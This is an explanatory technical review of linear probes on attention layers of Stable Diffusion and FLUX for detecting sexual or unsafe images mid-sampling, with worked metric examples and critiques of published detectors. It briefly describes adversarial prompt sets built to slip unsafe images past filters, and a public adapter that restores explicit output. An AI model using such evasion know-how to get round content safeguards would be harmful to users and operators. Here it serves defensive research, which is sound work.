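# Linear probes on attention activations for detecting unsafe content during diffusion sampling

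## Diffusion sampling, attention layers and linear probes

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture matching a written prompt. It removes the noise gradually, usually over a few dozen steps. Researchers mostly study Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two model families whose weights anyone can download. Both can produce sexual, violent or otherwise harmful pictures, sometimes from prompts that look innocent. One way to catch such pictures while they are still forming is to use a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the network's internal values and turns it into a score for "unsafe". Several published detectors take these values from the attention layers, which carry information from the words of the prompt to the regions of the image.

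### From noise to picture

Developers train a diffusion model on pictures that they have deliberately spoiled. They mix each training image with random noise in a known proportion, and the network learns to estimate the noise. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, give the standard formula for the mixture, which in slightly simpler notation is

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

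where z₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. The network receives zₜ, t and the prompt, and training pushes down the squared distance between its estimate and the true ε.

Doing this on pixels is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, therefore trained an autoencoder first. Its encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into pixels. All the noising and denoising happens on the latent. Generation then goes like this:

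1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word).
2. The sampler, an ordinary program that runs the network in a loop, draws a latent of pure noise.
3. The network takes the latent, the step number and the prompt vectors, and estimates the noise in the latent.
4. The sampler removes some of that noise. This completes one denoising step.
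5. The sampler goes back to point 3 with the cleaner latent. When the last step is over, the decoder turns the latent into an image.

FLUX uses a slightly different method. In *FLUX.1 Kontext*, Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) describe the version trained by their company, Black Forest Labs. Picture x and noise ε mix along a straight line, zₜ = (1 − t) · x + t · ε, and the network predicts the velocity ε − x, which points from the picture to the noise. The sampler starts at t = 1, so step 1 is the noisiest, and it subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity at each step until t reaches 0. This typically takes 50 to 250 runs of the network, a number the company reduces through an extra round of training called distillation. Safety researchers tend to use step counts at or below the low end of that range. Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation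 for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, run FLUX for 28 steps, and Yang and colleagues run Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 50.

Because the sampler is a loop, an operator can inspect the network's values after any step and stop before the decoder runs. This is useful only if the values already carry information about the final picture, and there is decent evidence that they do. According to *Diffusion Probe* (2026), the first steps mainly settle the global layout and the later ones refine local attributes. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) trained a language model to describe the final picture from the internal values of Stable Diffusion 3.5. At step 6 of 28, it did much better than a vision model that looked at the unfinished picture. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) makes its decision while the partial image still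 looks like white noise to a person. Neither method is linear, though, and a large model may extract information that no weighted sum would find.

### Where attention sits

In an attention layer every token has three vectors, a query, a key and a value. (Image tokens are small patches of the latent.) The layer compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

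A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d),  O = AV

Here Q, K and V are matrices whose rows are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query, and softmax turns scores into weights. A is the attention map and O is the attention output. If an image patch has weight 0.8 on the word "dog" and 0.2 on "grass", its row of the map is (0.8, 0.2), and its output is 0.8 times the value vector of "dog" plus 0.2 times that of "grass". This output may contain a hundred numbers or more. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned parameters.

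Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that processes the latent at several resolutions. In Rombach and colleagues' design, cross-attention layers take queries from the image and keys and values from the text, producing a map with one row for each image position and one column for each prompt token. Separate self-attention layers pass information between image positions. This separation makes it easier to track when a concept enters the image, because a word's influence has to pass through its own column of the cross-attention map. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that information enters the image through cross-attention layers, especially in the first steps.

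Newer models have replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, presented the variant studied in most of the safety work on transformers. This variant puts text and image tokens into one sequence and lets every token attend to every other. *Seg4Diff* (2025) splits the resulting attention map into four blocks: image to image, image to text, text to image and text to text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Concepts Lie Within?* that the image-to-text block does roughly the same job as the U-Net's cross-attention. However, a U-Net feeds the same prompt vectors into every cross-attention layer, while a transformer updates the text tokens from layer to layer, so in later layers the column for "dog" may represent much more than that word.

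FLUX has 57 blocks. In the first 19 (double-stream blocks), text and image tokens have separate weights and interact only through attention. In the remaining 38 (single-stream blocks), they share weights. Azam and colleagues reverse these two counts, which matters when looking up a layer by number. Each block has 24 heads, for a total of 1,368. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Zhang and colleagues count 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens, so each head's map contains 1,536 by 1,536 attention weights. That is about 2.4 million numbers per head and 3.2 billion across the network at every sampling step. No one has enough labelled images to fit a separate probe weight to each of these numbers without some constraint, and much of the difference between detectors is in how they reduce these numbers.

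Methods also differ in whether they read attention maps or attention outputs. A map records how strongly tokens draw on each other, and an output is the vector each token receives as a result. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in FLUX. It added noise to photographs of known objects, ran the network on them, and tried to identify which patches belonged to the object. It scored each patch by comparing its vector with a vector for the object's name, without training anything. On the 4,276 images of the ImageNet-Segmentation benchmark, attention outputs correctly labelled 83.07% of pixels as object or background, compared with 74.92% for cross-attention maps and 45.78% for the value vectors before any mixing.

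The segmentation test favours attention outputs over maps, but it starts from the knowledge that the object is there, whereas a safety detector has to decide whether it is. Maps have another weakness that the test couldn't show. A detector that looks at the column for a risky word needs the prompt to contain one, and Zhang and colleagues observe that adversarial prompts, which are designed to get unsafe pictures past the filters, often spread the meaning over several words that are each ambiguous. Maps are easier to interpret, though, because a high value shows which token drew on which.

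### The linear probe

To build a probe, a researcher leaves the image model untouched, runs it on many prompts, records the chosen internal values x₁ to xₙ for each run, and labels each run safe (y = 0) or unsafe (y = 1). Logistic regression then looks for weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the bias, such that

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

gives a probability p close to the label. The second formula squeezes any sum s into the range from 0 to 1, with s = 0 landing on 0.5.

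Suppose a probe has three inputs, each the average attention from one head to some token. The inputs are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10, the weights are 8, 0 and −4, and the bias is −1.5. The sum is 2.4 + 0 − 0.4 − 1.5 = 0.5, which gives a probability of about 0.62. An operator would stop this picture with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.7.

Training requires a measure of how wrong the probe is, usually cross-entropy, −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], averaged over the examples. If the picture in the toy case was unsafe, the loss is −ln 0.62, about 0.48. If it was safe, the loss is −ln 0.38, about 0.97. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. For example, a probe that gives 0.99 to a safe picture has a loss of about 4.6.

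With thousands of inputs and few examples, a probe can fit its training set by coincidence. The L1 penalty counters this by adding β(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) to the loss, where β is a constant the researcher picks. Each unit of weight adds β to the loss, however small the weight already is. So if a head would lower the original loss by less than β per unit of weight, its best weight is exactly zero, like the 0 in the example, and the operator doesn't need to record that head. Azam and colleagues fit a sparse regressor of this kind to FLUX's attention maps, with no bias term in their formula. Dropping the bias in the toy example would raise the sum to 2 and the probability to 0.88.

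A linear probe is about the least flexible classifier there is, which is part of its appeal for research. It does little more than add up the model's activations, so when it succeeds, that is mostly because of the activations themselves. Yang and colleagues used a five-layer network for their detector. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a tiny vision encoder to predict a picture's quality about a fifth of the way through sampling. Results from these more flexible classifiers show that the information is present, but not how simply the diffusion model stores it.

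### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector gives three unsafe pictures scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three safe ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With an alarm threshold of 0.55, it classifies five of the six correctly. Its accuracy is therefore 83%, though this depends on the threshold.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one. The detector orders eight of the nine such pairs here correctly, failing only where the unsafe case scores 0.4 and the safe one 0.5, so its AUROC is 0.89. Random scoring would average 0.5. Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely. When Yang and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service on undisguised prompts, its accuracy was 57.50%, not much better than guessing, but its AUROC was 88.88%. The service ranked the prompts quite well, but its threshold was poorly set for this test.

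The third number operators care about is the false-positive rate at 95% recall. Recall is the share of unsafe cases that a detector catches, so this rate is the share of safe cases flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unsafe ones. In the toy example, catching all three unsafe pictures requires a threshold of 0.4, which also flags one safe picture in three. The detector of Yang and colleagues has an AUROC of 95.48% on undisguised prompts, but its false-positive rate at 95% recall on the same prompts is 26.12%. On adversarial prompts, that rate is 7.44%.

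How much a false-positive rate matters depends on how common unsafe requests are. Researchers nearly always test on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, but real traffic has a very different mix. If 1% of requests are unsafe and a detector has 95% recall with a 5% false-positive rate, then out of 10,000 requests it catches 95 of the 100 unsafe ones and flags 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct. On a balanced test set, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. At 1% prevalence and the same recall, a false-positive rate of 26.12% lowers the share of correct alarms to about 3.5%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be just under 1%. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

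### Test prompts and picture classifiers

The same few prompt sets turn up in paper after paper:

- I2P: 4,703 hand-written prompts that cover seven kinds of harm, from sexual content and violence to self-harm and illegal activity.
- SneakyPrompt: machine-altered prompts that aim to get past safety filters.
- MMA-Diffusion: machine-made adversarial prompts, of which Zhang and colleagues use 1,000 sexual ones.
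- Ring-A-Bell: prompts that test whether a concept is really gone after developers have tried to remove it from a model.
- UnlearnDiffAtk: a set with the same purpose, 142 prompts strong in the tests of Zhang and colleagues.
- COCO: plain captions of everyday photographs, which serve as the safe examples.

Researchers classify I2P differently. Yang and colleagues treat its prompts as undisguised unsafe requests, while Zhang and colleagues list it among their adversarial sets, so a result "on adversarial prompts" can refer to quite different kinds of prompts. COCO captions are very tame, so a false-positive rate on COCO is weak evidence of how a detector handles swimwear, medical drawings or paintings of nudes, where one would expect false alarms. A detector trained with I2P as the unsafe set and COCO as the safe set could also learn to separate them partly by writing style rather than content.

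Many I2P prompts produce nothing objectionable, so researchers run a classifier over the finished images. The most common choice, NudeNet, detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Azam and colleagues count detections that score above 0.6, while Zhang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.7. The totals also depend on which body parts are included. In Zhang and colleagues' figures for FLUX without any safeguard, bellies, armpits and feet make up 44% of the total for sexual content. Researchers also use Q16, which classifies whole images as acceptable or inappropriate and covers more than nudity.

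The measured rate of unsafe content can depend heavily on which classifier labels the images. Azam and colleagues used as their baseline a copy of FLUX with an add-on that makes it produce explicit images. On I2P, NudeNet flagged 56.3% of its output, while Qwen-VL, a general vision-language model that the researchers asked to judge safety, rated 8.1% unsafe. A probe trained on one set of labels would score poorly against the other.

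### Before, during or after generation

A prompt filter checks the request before the model starts generating. It takes very little compute, but users can try to evade it with misspellings or vague wording. A finished-image filter, such as the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, checks the actual picture, but only after the operator has used all the compute needed to generate it. In-generation detection runs between these two points, during sampling.

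The usual argument for probing during sampling is that it combines the strengths of both, and part of that argument holds up better than the rest. Yang and colleagues decide at step 5 of 50, which saves 90% of the steps for each picture they stop. At 1% prevalence and 95% recall, however, stopping the unsafe pictures saves less than 1% of an operator's total computing. False alarms would save more, but by refusing harmless requests. The savings would be even smaller for a model distilled to very few steps.

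Robustness is the better reason, since a disguised prompt must still lead the network to the unsafe picture, whatever its wording. However, the evidence that prompt filters are weak is odder than the papers suggest. Yang and colleagues tested seven prompt filters, and all seven were more accurate on the adversarial prompts than on the undisguised ones. The two sets aren't quite comparable, because the adversarial one contains only sexual prompts. Still, the filters seem to have struggled mainly with the undisguised I2P prompts, which are perhaps less explicit than their reputation suggests.

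None of the three positions protects a model that a user runs on their own computer, because the user can delete the check. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume an adversary who can send prompts and see the results but can't access the weights or the defence.

### Detecting and suppressing

Many papers on attention and safety report how well their methods suppress unsafe content, but not how well they detect it. They alter the generation so that the unsafe content doesn't appear, and count the unsafe images before and after. Zhang and colleagues divide the count after by the count before and call the result the risk rate. Azam and colleagues report that their method lowered NudeNet's figure on I2P from 56.3% to 39.6%, but give no accuracy, AUROC or false-positive rate for the regressor it contains.

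One can't infer the detector's quality from such numbers. A method might recognise every unsafe case but intervene too weakly to change the image. It might also recognise very few and still lower the count by shifting all images towards modesty. Image-quality scores on COCO captions would reveal a strong shift but probably miss a mild one.

Judging a detector by a measure used for concept erasure is also misleading. Concept erasure retrains or steers a model so that it no longer produces a given concept. Yang and colleagues compare their detector with erasure methods by the share of unsafe prompts that still succeed. On sexual I2P prompts, that share is 12% for the detector and 76% for ESD, a well-known erasure method. But the measure doesn't count the safe requests that the detector blocks, and an erased model blocks none. A detector that blocked every request would score 0%.

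## Which attention layers hold a linearly readable concept, and at which step

Anyone building a probe for a diffusion model must choose which layer to read and at which step. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 self-attention and 16 cross-attention layers, so a run of 50 steps offers 1,600 combinations. One way to choose is to train a separate probe on each combination and compare their accuracy. Researchers have done this for harmless properties of a picture, such as its depth or a person's apparent age, and some of their findings should also help with detecting unsafe content.

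### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's images usually have convincing perspective, although its developers trained the first version without depth data. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes to look for depth inside the network. They generated 1,000 images with version 1.4, using 15 steps for each. To label the finished images, they used one existing vision model to mark the main object and another to estimate the depth at every pixel. They then removed damaged images, images without depth and, for ethical reasons, explicit sexual and violent images, so the remaining 246 training images and 371 test images contain none of the content that a safety probe has to detect.

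The researchers trained 240 linear probes for each task, one on the output of each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps. Each probe processes one image position at a time, using the same weights at every position, so it produces a coarse map. The researchers enlarged these maps to the size of the picture. They scored the object maps with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

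Probes on the self-attention layers reached an average Dice coefficient of 0.84 at step 5, and probes on those in the decoder half of the U-Net averaged 0.85 at step 15. In one example, the probe outlined the object at step 2, when the vision model that supplied the labels detected nothing in the noisy image. The latent doesn't seem to contain this information in any simple form, since a probe on the image autoencoder, which works from the latent alone, scored 0.15 at step 5.

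To check that the probes weren't succeeding by coincidence, Chen and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights, and the best scored 0.30. Probes on convolutional layers generally did worse than those on self-attention layers. They improved only where the network had shrunk the image to 8 by 8 positions, so that a small filter could cover much of it. The researchers think this is because depth depends on the whole scene, which a self-attention layer can process at once.

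### One probe for every layer and step

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* applied the same idea to choices that a prompt leaves open. If a user asks for "a photo of a person", the picture will show someone of a particular apparent gender, age and race, even though the prompt mentions none of these. The researchers wanted to find the layers where the choice is easiest to read, and then to change it there. They worked as follows:

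1. Run the image model on general prompts such as "portrait photo of a person", and record the activations at every layer and step. They used about 3,000 samples.
2. Label each finished picture, for example as male or female, with a classifier based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text.
3. Pool the activations by averaging them over all image positions, which leaves one vector per picture for each layer and step.
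4. Standardise each number in the vector: subtract its mean over the training pictures and divide by its standard deviation.
5. Fit a logistic regression for each layer and step.
6. Map the weights back to the original scale by dividing each one by the standard deviation from point 4.
7. Normalise the weight vector, so that its length is 1.
8. Add a multiple of this vector to the layer's activations while generating new pictures. A positive multiple pushes the picture towards one class and a negative multiple pushes it away.

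Fitting all the probes took about 14 minutes on a machine with 288 processor cores.

The researchers pooled the activations mainly to save storage. They estimate that a single layer's activations would fill 183 GB unpooled and 0.2 GB pooled, figures consistent with 3,000 pictures, 50 steps and two bytes per number. But pooling can hide small unsafe details from a detector. Because the probe is linear, its score for the average vector equals the average of its scores at the separate positions, so if an unsafe detail covers 26 of 256 positions, the other 230 dilute it. A probe that reads each position separately, as Chen and colleagues' did, could flag a picture based on its highest score instead. In the supplement to *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, the researchers tried ten random patches per picture instead of the average, and steering became slightly worse. But a portrait fills much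 of the frame, so that experiment is weak evidence about small details.

Standardising puts all the inputs on the same scale. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 10 across the training pictures and another has 0.1. A change of 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first and ten standard deviations in the second. Without standardising, a penalty on large weights would restrict the second activation much more, because it needs a larger weight to have the same effect per standard deviation. If the fitted weights after standardising are 2 and 1, dividing each by its activation's standard deviation gives 2/10 = 0.2 and 1/0.1 = 10, which apply directly to the raw activations.

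The normalised vector is enough for steering, but a detector also needs a threshold, and the vector no longer includes the bias and scale that would have set one. Normalising doesn't change AUROC, because dividing every score by the same positive number keeps the scores in the same order.

### Coarse layers near the middle

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probe accuracy for gender is highest around the middle block, where the U-Net works at its lowest resolution. The researchers plotted the accuracies but gave no table of values. They also listed the layers they chose for steering. For gender, they used four self-attention layers, one in the middle block and three in the first decoder block that has attention. The layers for age and race came from the same two blocks, apart from one in the encoder. All of these layers have 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 positions and 1,280 numbers at each position, according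 to Chen and colleagues' list of layer sizes for the same U-Net design. The method section describes ranking layers by training accuracy, which can favour layers with more inputs, but the published comparison of layers uses test data.

The researchers also tried SDXL, a larger U-Net model, with the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which usually produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Steering towards Obama succeeded in 83 of 100 pictures when they used the 20 self-attention layers with the most accurate probes, compared with 51 when they used 20 random layers. Steering through all 70 layers succeeded in 91, but altered the rest of the picture much more. Probe accuracy is therefore a useful guide for choosing layers, though the 51 successes with random layers suggest that the relevant information is spread fairly widely across them.

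Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram identified the same decoder block using a different method in *Revelio*. They added noise to real photographs, ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them with an empty prompt, and trained a small convolutional network to classify the photographs from the activations. On a set of cat and dog breeds, accuracy was 88.61% with the decoder block and 69.97% with the middle block. The gap was much smaller on Caltech-101, whose categories are as different as elephants and sailing ships. In a transformer-based image model, a block in the middle of the stack gave the highest accuracy on the breeds, also 88.61%.

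To see what individual layers encode, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few active features. For each feature, they took the ten images that activated it most and measured the spread of their class labels. A low spread means the feature responds to few classes. On the breeds, the spread was 8.59 in the decoder block and 9.48 in the middle block. On Caltech-101 the order was reversed, with 21.33 in the decoder block and 9.35 in the middle block. The measure is crude because it treats arbitrary class numbers as quantities. Still, the results fit the idea that the middle block represents overall shape and the decoder block represents finer differences.

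The best layer for a safety probe may thus depend on how fine a distinction the probe has to make. Telling a nude from someone in a swimsuit is probably closer to telling breeds apart than to the coarse task of telling a person from a landscape. If so, a nudity probe should do better in the decoder block than in the middle, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Self-attention or cross-attention

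*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* finds that probes placed after self-attention are substantially more accurate than probes placed after cross-attention. The researchers then steered the same blocks at each point and measured the distance between the resulting mix of people and a target mix. For gender, steering after self-attention reduced this distance from 0.564 to 0.085, while steering after cross-attention reduced it only to 0.365. Self-attention also did better for age (0.273 against 0.612) and race (0.298 against 0.428). When the researchers retrained the layers instead of steering them, cross-attention gave the better result for age and race, so the advantage of self-attention doesn't hold for every kind of intervention.

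Cross-attention probes should be weak in this experiment because the value vectors in a U-Net's cross-attention come from the prompt alone. For pictures that share a prompt, V is the same, and pooling the output O = AV gives āV, where ā is the average attention to each prompt token. The pooled outputs can therefore differ only in how much weight they give to words like "photo" and "person", none of which indicates a gender. Self-attention takes its values from the picture itself, so its output can reflect anything already forming there. The researchers similarly suggest that self-attention spreads chance cues in the noise, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, until they form one consistent person.

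By the same reasoning, cross-attention should be more informative when the prompt does name the concept, because V then changes with it. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, provide some evidence for this in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For each attention head they multiplied the value matrix by the output matrix, which gives one fixed matrix from text to image features. They then split that matrix into separate components by singular value decomposition. Each component has an input direction u, an output direction and a strength σ. Its score for a concept is the size of

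σ (c₁ · u − c₀ · u)

where c₁ and c₀ are the average text vectors of a prompt with and without the concept. Removing the 15 to 20% of components that scored highest for nudity led to clothed figures or empty scenes. Removing more than 30% could damage picture quality in general. So nudity that the prompt asks for passes through a limited part of cross-attention, which is encouraging for a probe there, although Bae and colleagues did not train one. (How far single heads specialise in a concept is a separate matter, which the method called Attention Head Vectors takes up.)

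*Diffusion Probe* also gets better results from cross-attention, but for a different target. It trains a small convolutional network to predict a finished picture's ImageReward, a score from a model of human preferences that depends partly on how well the picture fits the prompt. Predictions from cross-attention maps had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true scores, compared with 0.61 for self-attention maps. Cross-attention maps suit this task well because they link words to regions of the picture. In the paper's examples, when the diffusion model was going to leave out an object, attention to the object's name was spread thinly over the picture instead of being concentrated in one place.

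A safety detector has to handle concepts the prompt names and concepts it doesn't specify, so it would make sense to give a probe both kinds of input and learn their weights during fitting.

### From apparent gender to unsafe content

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* examines gender, age, race, hair colour, mood, the identity of a president and the pose of a dog, none of which is unsafe. Its findings may still apply when a harmless-looking prompt produces a naked person, because the prompt has probably left the clothing unspecified, just as "a photo of a person" leaves the gender unspecified. Self-attention in the coarse layers of the U-Net is therefore a reasonable place for the first probe.

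Such a probe might not be as accurate on unsafe content. Most of the prompts in the study ask for a portrait of one person, so the pictures are alike in nearly everything except the attribute being probed. Unsafe pictures vary in setting, style and number of people, and "unsafe" covers several unrelated kinds of content. The probe would have to put all of them on the same side of the threshold using a single weighted sum.

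The researchers also trained probes to tell, from activations alone, whether an image showed an attribute such as "younger" by chance or because the prompt asked for it. Test accuracy was 88.86% for "younger", 70.54% for "woman", 62.08% for "man" and 56.77% for "sad", where chance is 50%. They conclude that the network uses different mechanisms when a prompt specifies an attribute and when it leaves the attribute open. A simpler explanation is possible, since people may look younger when the prompt asks for a younger person. Under either explanation, a detector trained on prompts that openly ask for unsafe content would face a distribution shift when a harmless-looking prompt produces an unsafe image.

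That shift may not matter much. Steering gender with probes from general prompts gave a distance of 0.089 to the target mix, compared with 0.087 for probes from explicit prompts. The explicit-prompt figures are identical to the paper's headline result for gender, which suggests that the headline result came from explicit prompts. The two sets of probes must have found similar directions, or at least about equally effective ones. But steering is a weak test of how well a probe classifies, because a direction can move images the right way on average and still misclassify many of them.

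### An early alarm or an accurate one

The step matters as much as the layer. *Diffusion Probe* gives the clearest figures for how prediction improves during sampling. It used 15,000 COCO captions for training and 5,000 for testing, and ran each image model for 25 steps. The AUROC values below measure how well the predictor separates images above the median quality score from those below it. Qwen-Image, like FLUX, is a diffusion transformer.

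| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| FLUX | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement comes before step 5. After that, the differences are about as small as those between neighbouring steps. On FLUX, for example, AUROC is 0.90 at step 6 and 0.87 at step 7. A predictor trained on FLUX transferred reasonably well to SDXL, with an AUROC of 0.81. These values are probably inflated, because the researchers picked test pictures with a wide range of quality. Detecting an unsafe class that made up 1% of requests would be a very different task, so the change in AUROC across steps is more informative than its absolute values.

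Other curves flatten at roughly similar points. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, depth and foreground probes improved quickly up to step 5 of 15 and then barely changed. The gender probes were weak for the first 15 steps, probably out of 50, and the researchers began steering only after that. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports a rank correlation with ImageReward on FLUX of 0.71 after 10% of the steps, and 0.99 after both 20% and 30%. However, the predictor may have done worse at 10% only because it was trained on activations from between 20% and 60% of the way through.

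Most of these curves level off somewhere between a fifth and two fifths of the way through sampling, though the comparison is rough because samplers remove noise at different rates. *Revelio* is harder to compare because it uses noise levels from 0 (clean) to 1,000 (pure noise). Its results for breeds were best at level 25, close to the end of sampling. For the broad Caltech-101 categories, the features were purest at level 200, about step 40 of 50, and much less pure at level 500, about halfway. Fine distinctions may become readable later than coarse ones. However, the photographs were paired with an empty prompt, and a real prompt would give the network information from the first step.

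In other diffusion models, the first step can already be informative. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026) used models that turn noise into a path for a car, generated 16 candidate paths per scene, and tried to pick a good one early. In the Alpamayo planner with one front camera, choosing at random gave an average error of 3.76 metres. A linear probe on the initial noise did no better, at 3.79, but a nonlinear one reached 3.26. After a single pass through the planner, a linear probe on its activations reached 3.09. So the noise already contained useful information about the outcome, and one pass made it linearly readable.

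Waiting until the last of the ten passes brought no improvement. Waiting did help in another planner, whose sampler adds fresh noise at every step, but switching that noise off removed most of the benefit. This is consistent with later randomness changing the outcome, though switching the noise off also changed the candidate paths. A later check might work better for the same reason in an image sampler that adds noise during sampling. The driving result does not show that a first-step safety alarm would work, because the Alpamayo reader ordered only 64.7% of path pairs correctly. That is enough to improve on a random choice among 16 candidates but far too low for deciding whether to refuse a request.

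How early to check a picture depends on the purpose of the check. One use in *Diffusion Probe* is to start ten pictures from different noise and finish only the most promising. Checking at step 5 reduces the total time from 147 to about 43 seconds. Waiting until step 10 would add 45 steps for the nine discarded pictures, nearly as many as two full pictures take. For a safety filter that stops 1% of requests, the same delay adds 5 steps out of 25 to one request in a hundred, or 0.2% of the total computing. If the delay reduced the false-positive rate from 5% to 4%, the filter would wrongly flag about one fewer safe request in every hundred, which seems well worth the extra computing.

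An early alarm is more useful if the operator wants to change the picture rather than refuse it. Chen and colleagues tried to move the main object by altering self-attention outputs until their probe's output matched a new position. This worked reasonably well in the first five of 15 steps, with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69 between the intended and actual positions, compared with 0.46 for the unaltered pictures. Later interventions could not move the object effectively. Steering gender, however, still worked after step 15 and preserved more of the original composition. Adding clothes to a figure may also be possible that late, but removing the figure probably requires an alarm in the first few steps, when the gender probes, at least, were still weak.

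## Logistic regression on attention maps in FLUX: Introspective Attention Modulation

Azam and colleagues work on unsafe pictures, which none of the probes in the experiments on layers and steps had to detect. Their method, Introspective Attention Modulation, fits logistic regressions to the attention maps of FLUX, then uses the fitted weights during sampling to shift attention away from patterns associated with nudity. The researchers report no accuracy or AUROC for these linear probes in the main text, so most of what one can learn about them comes from working through the equations.

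### A copy of FLUX tuned for nudity

FLUX.1-dev, the version in the experiments, produces explicit pictures less readily than early Stable Diffusion models, but anyone who has the weights can change that cheaply. The usual tool is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a small add-on that alters the network's weight matrices:

M′ = M + α · BC

Here M is an original matrix, B and C are two thin matrices trained on new pictures, and α sets the adapter's strength between 0 and 1. If M has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, it contains 9.4 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32, in which B has 32 columns and C has 32 rows, changes M using only about 197,000 numbers.

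Azam and colleagues applied a public adapter to FLUX that makes it generate explicit content. The adapter has rank 32 and 200 million parameters. All their numerical results for FLUX come from this adapted copy. It is a hard test for concept erasure, since an adapter can restore what erasure removed. The most plausible real setting is a hosting service that runs adapters its customers upload, where the operator controls the sampler but not all of the network's weights.

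### Two runs of the network per step

Each of the 28 denoising steps goes like this:

1. Run the network on the current latent, and keep the attention map of every head.
2. Score each map with the learned weights and add up the scores.
3. Change the maps in five small optimisation steps that lower the total score while limiting the changes.
4. Run the network again on the same latent, with the changed maps in place of the ones it would compute itself.
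5. Update the latent with the velocity from the second run.

A picture therefore takes at least 56 runs of the network instead of 28. The main text gives no running time.

FLUX has no separate cross-attention to change because text and image tokens share a single attention operation. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes this for the double-stream blocks and *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) for the single-stream ones. The self-attention and cross-attention maps that Azam and colleagues refer to are therefore two parts of one map, and an image patch's weights on text and on other patches together add up to 1. If the method cuts a patch's weight on a risky word from 0.1 to 0.02, the patch's other weights have to grow by about 9% to keep the total at 1. Some of the attention moves to harmless words and some to the rest of the picture, which may also show what the risky word describes.

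### One regression per head

For each head, the researchers look for the weights W that minimise

Σᵢ BCE(yᵢ, σ(⟨W, Aᵢ⟩)) + β‖W‖₁

Aᵢ is the head's attention map for training example i. The product ⟨W, Aᵢ⟩ multiplies every entry of the map by the matching weight and sums the results. The function σ turns that score into a probability, BCE is the cross-entropy loss, and the last term is the L1 penalty. Azam and colleagues write that the label y "indicates safety", but y = 1 has to mean unsafe, because the sampler later pushes the score down.

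The probe has no bias term, so a picture with none of the patterns it has learned gets a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. Because attention weights are never negative, the probe can score a picture as safe only by putting negative weights on patterns typical of safe pictures. During sampling, the method increases attention at the entries with negative weights, so it strengthens "safe" patterns as well as weakening unsafe ones.

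As written, the formula fits each head separately, and the method then adds up all 1,368 scores instead of fitting one probe to all the heads. A joint fit would give little weight to a head that only duplicates information from other heads and none to a head that contributes only noise, while a plain sum counts every head in full. Suppose that unsafe pictures raise the scores of 50 heads by 1 and leave the others unchanged, and that every head's score varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1. A sum over the 50 useful heads would separate safe from unsafe almost perfectly, but a sum over all 1,368 would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The L1 penalty can reduce this problem by setting all of a useless head's weights to zero, but the researchers don't report how many heads keep any weights.

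The main text also doesn't give the number of labelled examples. The researchers say they trained the probe once on labelled text-image pairs, disjoint from the test benchmarks, but they don't say who or what assigned the labels. Their description also leaves open how they obtained the attention maps. They could have recorded attention while generating the pictures, or added noise to finished pictures and run the network on those. The first procedure is closer to how the probe is used. It also matters whether the label describes the prompt or the picture, because many prompts that look unsafe produce harmless pictures.

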